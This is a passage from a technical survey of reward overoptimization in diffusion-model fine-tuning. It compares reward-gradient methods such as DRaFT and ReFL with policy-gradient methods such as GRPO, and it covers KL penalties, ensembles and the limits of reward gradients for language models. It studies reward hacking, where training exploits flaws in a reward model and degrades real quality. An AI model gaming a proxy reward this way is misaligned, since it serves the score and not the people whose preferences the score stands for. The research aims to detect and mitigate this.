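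Noise in the proxy's score and errors on unfamiliar answers both contribute to these curves. If the proxy's score were true quality plus independent noise, picking high-scoring answers would partly select for high noise. With equal variance in quality and noise, half of the gain in the proxy score would be real. The gold score would then rise more slowly than the proxy score, but with well-behaved noise it would never fall. For it to fall, the proxy has to be wrong about answers unlike those it was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length well after it stops helping. Gao and colleagues expect such failures on unfamiliar outputs to account for most of $\beta$.

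They also warn against using KL divergence to compare different optimizers. PPO reached a much larger KL divergence than best-of-$n$ for the same gain, so by this measure it was slower to optimize and to overoptimize. When they plotted the gold score against the proxy score, the two methods looked much more alike. PPO started with a larger gap between the two scores but reached a higher gold peak.

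The curves have held up well since. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the PPO formula also fits DPO and its relatives, with win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold score. Gao and colleagues had no clean formula for the effect of the amount of preference data, and Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supplied one. With $M$ comparisons, the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

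$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; D)}.$$

Once $D$ exceeds about $\log M$, further optimization brings no more gain. The experiments tested the dependence on $M$ with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. With noise-free labels, the formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the peak gold score. It implies very slow progress, since this 500-fold increase in comparisons raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40%. In the theory, the limit applies to any method that learns about quality only from the comparisons, so a better gradient could reach it sooner but not raise it. But the theory assumes that the rewards of different responses are independent, and the experiments selected or reweighted existing samples without training a generator.

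It is difficult to draw the same curves for DRaFT. When a sampler adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $s_t$ at each step, the KL divergence between the tuned and original versions of a step is

$$\frac{\lVert \mu_\theta-\mu_0\rVert^2}{2s_t^2},$$

where $\mu_\theta$ and $\mu_0$ are the two models' means. This grows without limit as the noise shrinks, and DRaFT's DDIM sampler adds no noise at all. Clark and colleagues used a substitute, the squared difference between the two models' noise predictions at the last step. The curves may also look worse for images, since Liu and colleagues consider visual reward models easier to exploit than those for text.

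### What happened to the image models

The fastest reported failure is in AlignProp, where Prabhudesai and colleagues' model generated the same image for every prompt within two epochs of full backpropagation. Their later runs with random truncation lasted 100 epochs. They attributed the failure to overoptimization, but exploding gradients could also explain it, because a few very large updates can destroy a model's ability to follow prompts without producing a high reward. In Clark and colleagues' experiments, the full 50-step gradient raised the training reward less than any shorter one, which would be surprising if the full gradient were especially good at exploiting the reward model.

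DRaFT's runs on the aesthetic score are a clearer case. The animal pictures improved at first, but the model later collapsed to producing very similar high-scoring images. This collapse follows from the objective, because expected reward has no term for variety and a model can maximize it by always drawing the single highest-scoring image. The aesthetic predictor also doesn't use the prompt, so the same image can score highest for all 45 animal names. HPSv2 and PickScore do use the prompt, so they favor different images for different prompts, but they don't reward variety among images for the same prompt. Clark and colleagues tried to prevent the collapse by randomly disabling parts of the aesthetic predictor during training, but even a dropout rate of 95% didn't help.

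Other rewards led to different failures. When Clark and colleagues rewarded pictures for being hard to compress, too much training filled them with fine, high-contrast texture and gave an octopus more than eight arms. The reward measured compressibility correctly but left out everything else that people want from a picture of an octopus. In the cat experiment, by contrast, the reward was a learned network, a ResNet-50 classifier, which relied on texture and so classified cat-like fur as a cat. Models trained on human preferences overgeneralized too, and sometimes produced elaborate pictures when the prompt asked for a simple drawing.

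Scoring the pictures with a reward model not used in training can help detect overoptimization. One-step DRaFT raised the HPSv2 score by 0.077 when it trained on HPSv2, but by only 0.018 when it trained on PickScore. Both reward models are meant to predict human preferences. The gap partly reflects differences between their datasets and annotators, but some of the extra gain from training on HPSv2 probably comes from quirks that PickScore doesn't share.

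Human ratings are the closest substitute for a gold score. In the SRPO experiments, raters called fewer of FLUX.1-dev's images excellent after ReFL had raised its HPSv2.1 score by just 0.009. So a model can pass its peak quality after a very small rise in the training reward.

### How small slopes add up

A made-up example shows why the reward gradient is so effective at raising a score without improving the picture. Suppose that a reward model has learned a good deal about pictures but also has a spurious slope of 0.01 in each of 10,000 pixel directions. Changing one of these pixels by 1 changes the score by 0.01 and has no effect on quality. Now move every pixel by 0.1, each in the direction that raises the score. The total gain is

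$$10{,}000 \times 0.1 \times 0.01 = 10.$$

In the Bradley–Terry model, a lead of 10 means a predicted win probability of 99.995%.

A random move of the same length also changes every pixel by 0.1, but each change is equally likely to be up or down. Each pixel then adds or subtracts 0.001, and most of these contributions cancel. The score typically changes by $\sqrt{10{,}000}\times 0.001 = 0.1$, a hundredth of the change from following the gradient. The gradient's advantage grows with the square root of the number of pixels. With a million pixels, following the gradient by only 0.001 per pixel would add 10 to the score, 1,000 times the typical change from a random move of the same length.

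Adversarial examples arise in the same way. An attacker alters an image slightly, often invisibly, so that a classifier mislabels it. The alteration follows the classifier's gradient, so the change to each pixel adds a little to the classifier's error.

The example also suggests why the comparisons don't remove such slopes during training. The pictures in the dataset vary in these directions more or less at random, and a random shift of 0.1 in reward moves a predicted preference from 50% to 52.5%. An error of that size barely changes the pairwise loss. The error becomes large only after an optimizer has moved all the pixels in the directions that raise the reward.

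DRaFT and similar methods have less freedom than an attacker who edits pixels directly, because they change the generator's weights and can add only patterns that those weights can produce across many prompts and noise samples. This may be why overoptimization usually causes broad, easily visible symptoms, such as heavy saturation or repeated texture.

### Would a policy gradient find the same slopes?

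Several papers describe backpropagation as more prone to overoptimization than reinforcement learning. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models*, write that reinforcement learning is relatively less prone to it but less sample-efficient. *Advantage Weighted Matching* (2025) lists a higher risk of reward hacking among the drawbacks of ReFL-style training. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites an earlier paper's hypothesis that ReFL and DRaFT are more susceptible because they have direct access to reward gradients.

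The theory gives only partial support. Both kinds of gradient climb the same expected reward, so a policy gradient with enough samples follows the same spurious slopes. In the pixel example, suppose that GRPO adds random noise to the 10,000 pixels, scores $N$ noisy versions, and moves along the reward-weighted average of the noise. The cosine of the angle between this estimate and the true gradient is about

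$$\sqrt{\frac{N}{N+10{,}000}}.$$

With 24 samples the cosine is 0.05, and a move of the same length as before adds about 0.5 to the score instead of 10. With 10,000 samples it adds about 7, and with a million nearly 10. Spreading the samples over many updates instead of using one batch makes little difference, as long as the slopes stay the same. So reinforcement learning exploits these slopes more slowly because it needs more scored pictures, and it slows genuine improvement by the same factor. One would expect Zhang and colleagues' trade-off even if the two methods were equally harmful at equal reward.

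When a policy-gradient model follows a gradient estimated from 24 samples, most of its movement is in directions that don't affect the score. By the time it reaches a given score, it has probably moved further from the pretrained model than a backpropagation model with the same score. On a plot against this distance, like Gao and colleagues', backpropagation would appear to overoptimize sooner, just as best-of-$n$ does next to PPO, but the plot wouldn't show how the pictures compare in quality at equal reward.

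There are two better reasons to expect a difference. First, GRPO in effect maximizes a reward averaged over its sampler's noise, which flattens narrow bumps. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 shrinks a ripple of the form $\sin(10x)$ to about 1% of its height, so the ripple has almost no influence on training. DRaFT's deterministic sampler averages only over the starting noise, so it may exploit some narrow errors that GRPO misses. But averaging doesn't remove a steady slope like the one in the pixel example.

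The other reason is that ReFL and the best versions of DRaFT truncate the gradient to late sampling steps. Shen and colleagues saw more oversaturation and oversmoothing when they trained the late steps than when they trained the early ones. If truncation is the main cause, methods that train the early steps should have less of this problem.

### GRPO-trained image models hack rewards too

Experiments with GRPO show that a model can hack a reward without using the reward gradient. In *Pref-GRPO* (2025), ordinary GRPO training on HPSv2 kept raising the reward, but image quality began to collapse at around step 160, with severe oversaturation. Training on UnifiedReward, a different reward model, led to the same failure later in training. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* found that models trained with reinforcement learning exploited a wide range of rewards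 and produced unrealistic images full of artifacts. *The Image as Its Own Reward* (2025) reports that training on PickScore also tends to lower image quality.

In *GARDO*, He, Ye and colleagues (2025) report results for GRPO without a KL penalty on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. They trained one model on the accuracy of text in its images and another on GenEval. They used HPSv3 as an independent measure of quality, and measured diversity by comparing images within a group using features from a separate vision network.

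| Model | Training reward, before and after | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | – | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| GRPO on text accuracy, 600 steps | 0.58 → 0.93 | 8.11 | 18.15 |
| GRPO on GenEval, 2,000 steps | 0.63 → 0.95 | 6.73 | 15.6 |

The models learned to spell and count, but their pictures became noisy, with blurred backgrounds. Each reward is a rule that checks one property of a picture, so GRPO could degrade anything else without lowering the reward. This damage resembles the octopus more than the cat fur. The experiment shows that policy gradients can damage pictures and reduce diversity, but it doesn't show how readily they exploit the errors of a learned reward model. The HPSv2 run in *Pref-GRPO* is better evidence of that.

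GRPO has a weakness of its own because it divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards. Four pictures with scores of 0.301, 0.302, 0.303 and 0.306 get exactly the same advantages as four with scores of 1, 2, 3 and 6. When all the pictures in a group are about equally good, the differences in score may be only reward-model error, but the division makes the training signal as strong as if the differences were large. He and colleagues and *Pref-GRPO* both attribute part of the hacking they observed to this. Plain backpropagation doesn't rescale rewards within a group, although an optimizer such as AdamW rescales its gradients in a different way.

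### Comparisons at equal reward

It is hard to find an experiment that brings a backpropagation method and a policy-gradient method to the same score on the same reward model and then has people rate the pictures. Gao and colleagues made a similar comparison between PPO and best-of-$n$ by plotting gold score against proxy score, and the differences were modest.

For images, Zhang and colleagues proposed a test called cross-reward generalization. They train a model on one reward, track its scores on others, and treat a continuing decline in those scores as a sign of overoptimization. They developed the test alongside TDPO, their reinforcement learning method, which estimates a separate reward for each denoising step.

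Yan, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Explore or Converge?*, trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 with several methods until each reached an aesthetic score of about 6, then compared the resulting models on other metrics at similar reward. Their own method, SGPO, uses different rewards for the early, middle and late parts of sampling. DPOK is a 2023 policy-gradient method with a KL penalty. FID measures how far a set of pictures is from a reference set, and LPIPS measures how much the pictures differ from one another.

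| Method | Aesthetic score | FID (lower is better) | LPIPS (higher is more diverse) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 5.51 | – | 0.646 |
| DDPO | 6.00 | 95.2 | 0.601 |
| DPOK | 5.96 | 63.3 | 0.643 |
| TDPO | 6.07 | 101.4 | 0.517 |
| SGPO | 5.97 | 49.4 | 0.653 |

At nearly the same reward, the worst FID is twice the best. TDPO, which Zhang and colleagues designed to reduce overoptimization, has the worst FID and the least diversity, though Yan and colleagues ran this test to promote a competing method. They tested no backpropagation method, but if reinforcement learning methods differ this much among themselves, the result of any comparison with backpropagation will depend heavily on which of them are included.

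The LeapAlign experiments compared both approaches after the same number of iterations, not at the same reward, and ReFL beat DanceGRPO on all three of the other evaluators. If backpropagation were much more prone to exploiting HPSv2.1, its images would probably do worse on reward models it hadn't trained on. However, these evaluators may share some of HPSv2.1's weaknesses, and the human raters in the SRPO study thought ReFL had made FLUX worse.

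## What slows the overoptimization down?

A reward model is trained on pictures from existing generators, so its scores are most reliable for similar pictures. The simplest remedies therefore keep the tuned model close to its pretrained state. Others change the reward or the sampling steps trained with it.

### Holding the model back

Clark and colleagues compared three ways of staying close, using DRaFT-LV with HPSv2 as the reward. One was a KL penalty, with the squared difference in noise predictions standing in for the exact divergence. With this penalty, training maximizes

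$$r(x_0,c)-\alpha\,\lVert \epsilon_\theta(x_1,c,1)-\epsilon_{\text{pre}}(x_1,c,1)\rVert^2,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. Another was early stopping, which means using a checkpoint from partway through the run. LoRA scaling, the third, leaves training alone and shrinks its result. Each layer computes

$$h = Wx+\lambda BAx,$$

so that $\lambda=1$ gives the tuned model, $\lambda=0$ the pretrained one, and values in between give a blend.

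They then checked each version on PickScore, which had played no part in training. LoRA scaling reduced overfitting to HPSv2 more effectively than the other two, possibly because a scaled model keeps a weaker form of everything it learned in the full run, while an early checkpoint has learned from fewer prompts. LoRA scaling also takes little compute to tune, because a trainer can try many values of $\lambda$ on one finished model, whereas each value of $\alpha$ needs its own training run. For a model trained on a mixture of three rewards, Clark and colleagues settled on $\lambda=0.75$.

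This test can miss some errors because HPSv2 and PickScore are both fine-tuned from OpenCLIP-H. A flaw inherited from that network could raise both scores.

DRaFT's optimizer also applies weight decay, which keeps the model closer to the pretrained one by pulling the LoRA weights towards zero, but this helped only slightly. ReFL's denoising loss on captioned pictures has a similar purpose.

The KL penalty may do little more than slow training down. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) compared runs with and without the penalty at similar reward values and found similar reward hacking in both. If that holds generally, the penalty has much the same effect as stopping training early but takes more computation.

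### The target of a KL penalty

In theory, a KL penalty has a precise optimum. Let $p_{\text{pre}}$ be the pretrained model's distribution of outputs for a prompt and $p$ the tuned model's. The penalized objective is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}[r(x)]-\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_{\text{pre}}) = -\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\left[\log\frac{p(x)}{p_{\text{pre}}(x)\,e^{r(x)/\alpha}}\right].$$

The right-hand side only moves the reward inside the logarithm. The denominator is almost a probability distribution, except that it doesn't add up to 1. Dividing by its total, $Z$, gives

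$$p^*(x)=\frac{1}{Z}\,p_{\text{pre}}(x)\,e^{r(x)/\alpha},\qquad \text{objective}=\alpha\log Z-\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p^*).$$

A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The best possible model is therefore $p^*$, the pretrained distribution reweighted by the exponential of the reward.

Suppose the pretrained model produces two pictures equally often, and one scores 1 higher than the other. With $\alpha=1$, the ideal tuned model produces the higher-scoring picture 2.7 times as often as the other. With $\alpha=0.1$, the ratio is about 22,000.

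*Fine-Tuning of Continuous-Time Diffusion Models as Entropy-Regularized Control* (Uehara, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes a very small penalty from none. As $\alpha$ shrinks towards zero, $p^*$ concentrates on the best-scoring output that the pretrained model can produce. With no penalty, the optimizer may choose any output, including ones unlike anything the reward model was trained on. In practice the boundary is less sharp, because a sampler that adds Gaussian noise gives every image at least a tiny probability density.

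The same formula describes the optimum for language models with a KL penalty. *Fine-Tuning Discrete Diffusion Models via Reward Optimization* (Wang, Uehara and colleagues, 2024) proves it for diffusion models that generate discrete sequences such as DNA. *Fine-tuning of diffusion models via stochastic control* (2024) extends the analysis to f-divergences, a wider family of distances.

### Why a gradient method can miss it

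Plain DRaFT has no penalty, so its training objective doesn't target $p^*$. *Adjoint Matching* (Domingo-Enrich, Drozdzal and colleagues, 2024) shows that adding a KL term isn't enough to make a diffusion model sample from $p^*$. The usual penalty compares the tuned and pretrained sampling chains from the same starting noise. Training can then change what each starting noise turns into, but not how often the sampler draws that noise.

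For example, suppose there are two equally likely starting noises, A and B, and two possible pictures, a dull one with reward 0 and a good one with reward 1. The pretrained model makes the good picture 10% of the time from A and 90% of the time from B, or half the time overall. With $\alpha=1$, the ideal model $p^*$ would make it 73% of the time. Penalized training reweights the pictures separately for each starting noise, which gives 23% from A and 96% from B, an average of only 60%. If the sampler is deterministic, so that A always gives the dull picture and B the good one, the penalty prevents any change and the model still makes the good picture 50% of the time.

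DRaFT's squared difference avoids the infinite penalty, but its optimum isn't $p^*$ either. This penalty measures the change at a single step, and the truncated gradient adds further bias.

Domingo-Enrich and colleagues solve the problem by adding so much noise early in sampling that the finished picture no longer depends on the starting noise. In the example, A and B would then each give the good picture half the time before training and 73% afterwards. They call this noise schedule memoryless. For a flow-matching model that is a fraction $f$ of the way from noise to picture, and that mixes the two in proportions $1-f$ and $f$, the noise has strength

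$$\sigma(f)^2=\frac{2(1-f)}{f},$$

which is infinite at the start and zero at the end. The schedule is necessary only in training. Afterwards the tuned network can run with any sampler, including a deterministic one.

Their training method, Adjoint Matching, turns the reward gradient into a regression target. The program runs the noisy sampler, computes the reward gradient at the finished picture, and carries it back along the chain through the pretrained network. Writing $G_f$ for the gradient that arrives at latent $x_f$, and with velocities that point from noise towards the picture, it trains the network towards

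$$v_\theta(x_f)\;\to\; v_{\text{pre}}(x_f)+\frac{\sigma(f)^2}{2\alpha}\,G_f.$$

The exact pathwise gradient also contains derivatives of the difference between the tuned and pretrained models. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues prove that these terms average to zero at the optimum, and therefore omit them. *Improved techniques for fine-tuning flow models via adjoint matching* (2026) explains that $G_f$ is then generally not the true gradient, but the optimum stays the same. Using the pretrained network also helps because training cannot make its Jacobians steeper. However, the method requires a backward pass through the whole chain. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues report good diversity and better generalization than existing methods to preference models not used in training.

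An earlier method by Uehara and colleagues, ELEGANT, tried to reach $p^*$ by learning which starting noises to draw. It first trains a network to predict the final reward from the starting noise, then trains a second sampler to draw promising noises more often. In the example, this sampler would draw B more often than A. Finally, ELEGANT tunes the main model by backpropagation with a KL penalty. The method requires two additional networks, and the second sampler has to run every time the model generates a sample.

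Two other reward-gradient methods, VGG-Flow and Residual ∇-DB, add a learned correction to the reward gradient. *Reward Score Matching* found this correction negligible throughout generation. Removing it saved time without worsening the trade-off between reward and diversity.

### A test with a known true reward

In one experiment, Uehara and colleagues could look up the true reward, which is not possible in image experiments. The outputs were DNA sequences of eight letters, and the true reward was their binding activity with human transcription factors. For the reward, the methods used only a neural network trained to predict this activity.

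| Method | Reward model's score | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation, no penalty | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| Backpropagation, random truncation | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| Backpropagation, last fifth of the steps | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| PPO with KL penalty | 0.987 | 0.84 |
| ELEGANT | 0.989 | 0.88 |

Truncating the gradient hardly helped. The unpenalized model collapsed to a single sequence, and its true reward fell by about 0.1 while its predicted reward rose by the last 0.01. This is consistent with a KL penalty working mainly by keeping the optimizer from reaching the highest scores.

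The last two rows compare a policy gradient with backpropagation at the same penalty weight and nearly the same score, and backpropagation did slightly better. PPO also moved further from the pretrained model, as one would expect if much of its movement is noise. On the same task with a weaker penalty, both methods scored 0.98, but PPO's KL divergence was 110 and ELEGANT's was 82. On a protein task, PPO scored 0.96 with a divergence of 95, and ELEGANT scored 0.98 with a divergence of 32.

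This is evidence that a penalized reward gradient doesn't have to overoptimize more than PPO. But there are only 65,536 eight-letter DNA sequences, far fewer than there are possible images, and ELEGANT also had the advantage of learned starting noise.

### Penalizing the drift of the whole collection

A model can also drift in ways that are obvious only across many pictures, such as a preference for one colour. Passaro, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models*, penalize this directly. In a simple version of the idea, $\varphi(x)$ lists some measured features of a picture, and $m_\theta$ and $m_{\text{pre}}$ are the averages of those features over pictures from the tuned and pretrained models. Penalizing $\gamma\lVert m_\theta-m_{\text{pre}}\rVert^2$, where $\gamma$ sets the strength, amounts to giving each picture an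 extra reward of

$$-2\gamma\,(m_\theta-m_{\text{pre}})^{\top}\varphi(x).$$

If the tuned pictures have become too saturated on average, each one now loses reward in proportion to its saturation.

Passaro and colleagues derive extra rewards of this kind for several measures of distance and diversity. Their method matched the peak reward of models tuned with a KL penalty, with up to 29% more diversity and no additional drift. However, it needs enough pictures to estimate the averages, and it can correct only the kinds of drift that its features capture.

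### Using more than one reward model

If reward models make different mistakes, combining them should cancel some of the errors. In the earlier example of 10,000 pixels with spurious slopes, following the gradient raised the score by 10. If we average models whose slopes point up or down independently, a move of the same length raises the averaged score by only about 7 with two models and 5 with four. Averaging doesn't shrink slopes that all the models share.

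Clark and colleagues combined PickScore, HPSv2 and the aesthetic score with weights of 10, 2 and 0.05. They chose the weights by looking at sample images, and the weights differ so much because the rewards' gradients differ in size. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* reports that training on several rewards delayed reward hacking and made it milder. Hacking still took over with long enough training, so early stopping remained necessary.

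An ensemble contains several reward models trained for the same purpose. The optimizer can maximize the lowest of their scores, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. Researchers developed these objectives mainly for reinforcement learning on text, but both have usable gradients, so they can also be used with backpropagation if the reward models fit in memory. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) review this work in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* and note its main limit, which is that the optimizer still exploits an irrelevant feature when every model in the ensemble rewards it.

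GARDO, the method that He and colleagues built on GRPO, uses disagreement to decide which pictures need a KL penalty. They argue that a penalty on every picture slows useful learning, because it holds the model near a pretrained version that isn't very good. For each picture, GARDO computes $w(r)$, the share of the batch that the picture beats on the training reward. It does the same for two small auxiliary reward models, $r_1$ and $r_2$, which are the aesthetic predictor and ImageReward. The uncertainty is

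$$U(x)=w(r(x))-\tfrac12\big[w(r_1(x))+w(r_2(x))\big].$$

A picture that beats 95% of the batch on the training reward but only 40% and 50% on the other two rewards has an uncertainty of 0.5. GARDO applies the KL penalty only to the pictures with the highest uncertainty, and in He and colleagues' experiments, penalizing about 10% of pictures was enough to prevent hacking. It also periodically replaces the reference model with a recent copy of the tuned one, and increases the advantage of good pictures that differ from the rest of their group.

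The uncertainty test would also work with backpropagation. Win rates have no useful gradient, but the test doesn't need one because it only uses them to select which pictures to penalize. The diversity bonus would need a new form, since it works by increasing advantages, which backpropagation doesn't use. One drawback of updating the reference model is that the KL penalty no longer limits the total distance from the pretrained model.

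Ono and colleagues' own method, SignCert-PO, belongs more firmly to policy gradients. It considers whether a small error in the reward model could turn a response's advantage from positive to negative, which would make training discourage a response that it should encourage. Reward models for text usually compute the score as $w^{\top}h(y)+b$, where $h(y)$ is a vector of features. Subtracting the average score of the group gives the advantage $A_j=w^{\top}(h_j-\bar h)$. The smallest change in $w$ that can flip its sign has length

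$$\Delta_j=\frac{|A_j|}{\lVert h_j-\bar h\rVert}.$$

SignCert-PO multiplies each advantage by $1-\varepsilon/\Delta_j$, where $\varepsilon$ is the size of error to guard against, so responses whose advantages could easily change sign count for less. In tests on summarization and instruction following, it had the highest win rate in most settings, measured with a gold reward model. It adds little compute because it needs no additional reward models.

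Developers can also make the reward model more robust. Ono and colleagues describe methods that retrain it with more weight on the kinds of response the tuned model now produces, or that restrict what information it can use. SRPO compares two versions of a prompt, which removes some biases that don't depend on the wording. Larger reward models are still vulnerable to images unlike their training data, according to He and colleagues.

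### Two failed attempts to preserve diversity

Dropout in the aesthetic predictor, even at a rate of 0.95, didn't stop DRaFT's diversity collapse, probably because it didn't change which image scores highest on average. The predictor is a small network on top of CLIP, and Uehara and colleagues describe it as linear. In a linear network, dropout with the usual rescaling leaves the average score unchanged. It makes each gradient noisier, but the noise averages out over thousands of updates. The versions of the predictor that dropout creates also share the same training and therefore the same errors, unlike separately trained reward models.

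Clark and colleagues also tried adding a reward for differences between pictures in a batch. To save computation, they compared each picture with just one other, using either the pixels or LPIPS. Neither measure worked well. A large weight on LPIPS made the pictures more varied, but it lowered their aesthetic score and made them look overly stylized.

### Choosing which steps the reward trains

SGPO, a reinforcement learning method from Yan and colleagues, gives different parts of the sampling chain different goals. They argue that existing methods encourage shortcuts by giving every step the same final score, because the early steps have little connection with that score and the late ones can mostly only exaggerate details. Although they write that these methods "backpropagate" the final reward, the methods don't differentiate it.

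SGPO therefore rewards early steps for moving away from the starting noise. For middle steps, it uses the preference reward plus a bonus for changes to the predicted picture that improve its match with the prompt. It penalizes late steps for moving away from the pretrained model's picture. SGPO sets where each stage begins based on how much noise is left and how fast the CLIP score is changing.

When Yan and colleagues compared methods at similar aesthetic scores, SGPO ranked first or second on all 12 other metrics. Some of this advantage may come from the choice of reference images. They report no FID for the untuned model, which suggests that its pictures were the reference set, and SGPO's late reward directly discourages moving away from those pictures. SGPO's quality began to decline slightly once the aesthetic score passed about 7.

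In a separate experiment with PickScore as the reward, SGPO reached a set score in 6.6 hours, compared with 10.4 for the base method. Without the late-stage reward, SGPO took 6.8 hours and its outputs matched the prompt slightly less well.

SGPO removes the preference reward from the late steps, the only steps that ReFL and one-step DRaFT train directly. Shen and colleagues found that training on late steps caused the most oversaturation, which supports this choice. The closest equivalent for backpropagation is to send more of the gradient to earlier steps, as DRTune and Direct-Align do. SGPO's late-stage term is a squared difference between pictures, so a gradient method could use it directly.

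Other policy-gradient methods also give each step its own feedback. *PAST* (2026) adds rewards at intermediate steps and reports less hacking, using sample pictures as evidence. DenseGRPO, which Liu and colleagues review, scores the predicted clean picture before and after each step and rewards the improvement. It raised PickScore from Flow-GRPO's 22.5 to 23.1 and GenEval from 0.71 to 0.74. Higher scores show better optimization but provide little evidence about overoptimization.

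### Errors that stay hidden

All these remedies limit how far a model can exploit an error in the reward, but none of them detects the error. Even the exact optimum $p^*$ contains it. Suppose the reward model overrates oversaturated pictures by 0.5. With $\alpha=0.1$, tuning to $p^*$ multiplies the probability of such a picture, relative to that of an equally good picture without oversaturation, by 148. With $\alpha=1$ the factor is only 1.6, but the stronger penalty limits real improvements in the same way.

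Choosing $\alpha$, $\lambda$ or when to stop therefore requires another measure of quality. Gao and colleagues had a gold model, and Uehara and colleagues had binding data. People who train image models usually have only human raters and other reward models. A disagreement between two reward models shows that at least one is wrong but not which, and two that agree may share the same error. Clark and colleagues see a use for fast optimization here because it quickly exposes a reward model's flaws, which developers can then try to fix, although someone still has to look at the images to recognize those flaws.

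## Where do discrete tokens block the gradient?

The image methods depend on a smooth path from the generator's weights to the finished picture. In a language model, that path breaks at every token. Asadulaev, Ognev and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs*, trace the route from one position in the text to the next:

$$\text{hidden state} \to \text{logits} \to \text{token} \to \text{embedding} \to \text{next hidden state}$$

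A matrix multiplication turns the hidden state, the list of numbers the network has computed from the text so far, into logits. The program then draws a token. A token is only an index into the vocabulary, so the network looks up its embedding, a learned list of numbers that represents the token. Once the response is complete, the reward model does a similar lookup in its own embedding table.

Most of this is ordinary differentiable arithmetic, but the gradient runs into trouble at several points:

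| Step | Problem |
|---|---|
| The program draws a token | The derivative is zero almost everywhere |
| The token goes back into the generator | Its effect on later tokens passes through more draws |
| The reward model looks up the token | The two models may have different vocabularies |
| The reward model computes a score | The slope at one token may not predict the score of another |
| The program draws the token that ends the response | The number of positions changes abruptly |
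| A program or a written verdict replaces the score | There may be no derivative at all |

### Drawing a token

Suppose the vocabulary has two tokens, A and B, and the model has a single weight $\theta$. The program draws a number $u$ uniformly between 0 and 1 and outputs A if $u<\sigma(\theta)$, otherwise B. A earns a reward of 1 and B earns 0.

If $u$ is 0.3, the output is A when $\theta$ is above about $-0.85$ and B when it is below. The reward is therefore a step function of $\theta$, and its slope is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it is undefined. The same holds for any other $u$. Yet the expected reward is $\sigma(\theta)$, a smooth curve with slope 0.25 at $\theta=0$.

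Raising $\theta$ from 0 to 0.04 shows where that slope comes from. The probability of A rises from 0.50 to 0.51, so about 10 out of 1,000 draws flip from B to A. The average reward therefore rises by 0.01, or 0.25 per unit of $\theta$. As the change in $\theta$ shrinks, fewer draws flip, but each flip still changes the reward by 1. The pathwise gradient takes the limit separately for each draw. In that limit practically no draw flips, so the estimate is zero.

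Arya, Schauer and colleagues (2022), in *Automatic Differentiation of Programs with Discrete Randomness*, analyse the same failure with a biased coin and work out the missing part of the derivative. Suppose the coin lands heads with probability $p=0.6$. If $p$ rises by a small $\varepsilon$, each toss that came up tails has a probability of $2.5\varepsilon$ of becoming heads. Tails come up 40% of the time, so the expected number of heads per toss rises by $0.4\times2.5\varepsilon=\varepsilon$, which gives the correct derivative of 1. The same correction for a language model would need the reward of a response with a different token, which means running the generator and the reward model again.

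Always choosing the most likely token removes the randomness but doesn't help. The output is then A for every positive $\theta$ and B for every negative one, so even the expected reward becomes a step function.

The problem is older than reward models for text. In 2014, *Generative Adversarial Nets* introduced a method that trains a generator with the gradient of a second network, which classifies outputs as real or generated. The gradient has to pass through the output, as with a reward model, and the paper concluded that the method could not model discrete data. Goodfellow (2016) suggested in slides that REINFORCE could in theory handle discrete variables.

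### Each token affects the next

A response of 500 tokens has 500 draws, and the early ones influence the later ones. Suppose the two-token model now writes two tokens, and the reward is 1 if the second is A. The first token is A with probability $\sigma(\theta)$. After an A, the second token is A 90% of the time, and after a B only 20% of the time. At $\theta=0$ the slope of the expected reward is

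$$0.25\times(0.9-0.2)=0.175.$$

The first token affects the reward only through the second draw, so a method that made only the first draw differentiable would still get a gradient of zero.

Asadulaev and colleagues split the effect of one position on the next into a part that passes through the sampled token and a part that passes through attention, the operation by which a transformer uses what it computed at earlier positions. Attention is differentiable, so gradients can move between positions as long as the tokens stay fixed. But with the tokens fixed, a separate reward model gives the same score whatever the generator's weights are, so the attention path can carry gradients of the generator's log-probabilities but not of the reward.

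They also derive a bound on the missing part for a smoothed version of the draw. The bound shrinks as the generator becomes more certain of its next token, and they argue that the gap is small for most tokens because a pretrained model predicts most of them easily. The one-token example follows the same pattern, with a missing slope of $\sigma(1-\sigma)$, which is 0.25 when the model gives A a probability of 50% and 0.01 when it gives A a probability of 99%. The gap is therefore widest where more than one token is plausible, which is also where a change in the weights can most easily change the text.

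### The reward model between tokens

A reward model for text is differentiable from the embeddings onwards. Let $e_t$ be the embedding at position $t$, $f_t$ the reward gradient with respect to it, and $W_b$ the embedding of some other token $b$. Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients*, use a linear approximation to the score after swapping in $b$:

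$$R(\text{token } b \text{ at position } t)\;\approx\; R + f_t^{\top}(W_b-e_t).$$

This approximation is much faster than trying every possible token swap, which would take about 16 million runs of the reward model for a 500-token response and a vocabulary of 32,000. A single backward pass gives $f_t$ at all 500 positions, and estimating the effect of each swap then takes only simple multiplication. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026) uses a similar approximation to estimate how much each token contributes to the score.

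The approximation can fail because a swap is a long jump. Reward models train only on the embeddings of real tokens, and the pairwise loss depends only on the scores at those points. Imagine that embeddings have a single dimension, with "good" at 0 and "great" at 1, and that the reward is

$$r(x)=1+x-\tfrac12\sin(2\pi x).$$

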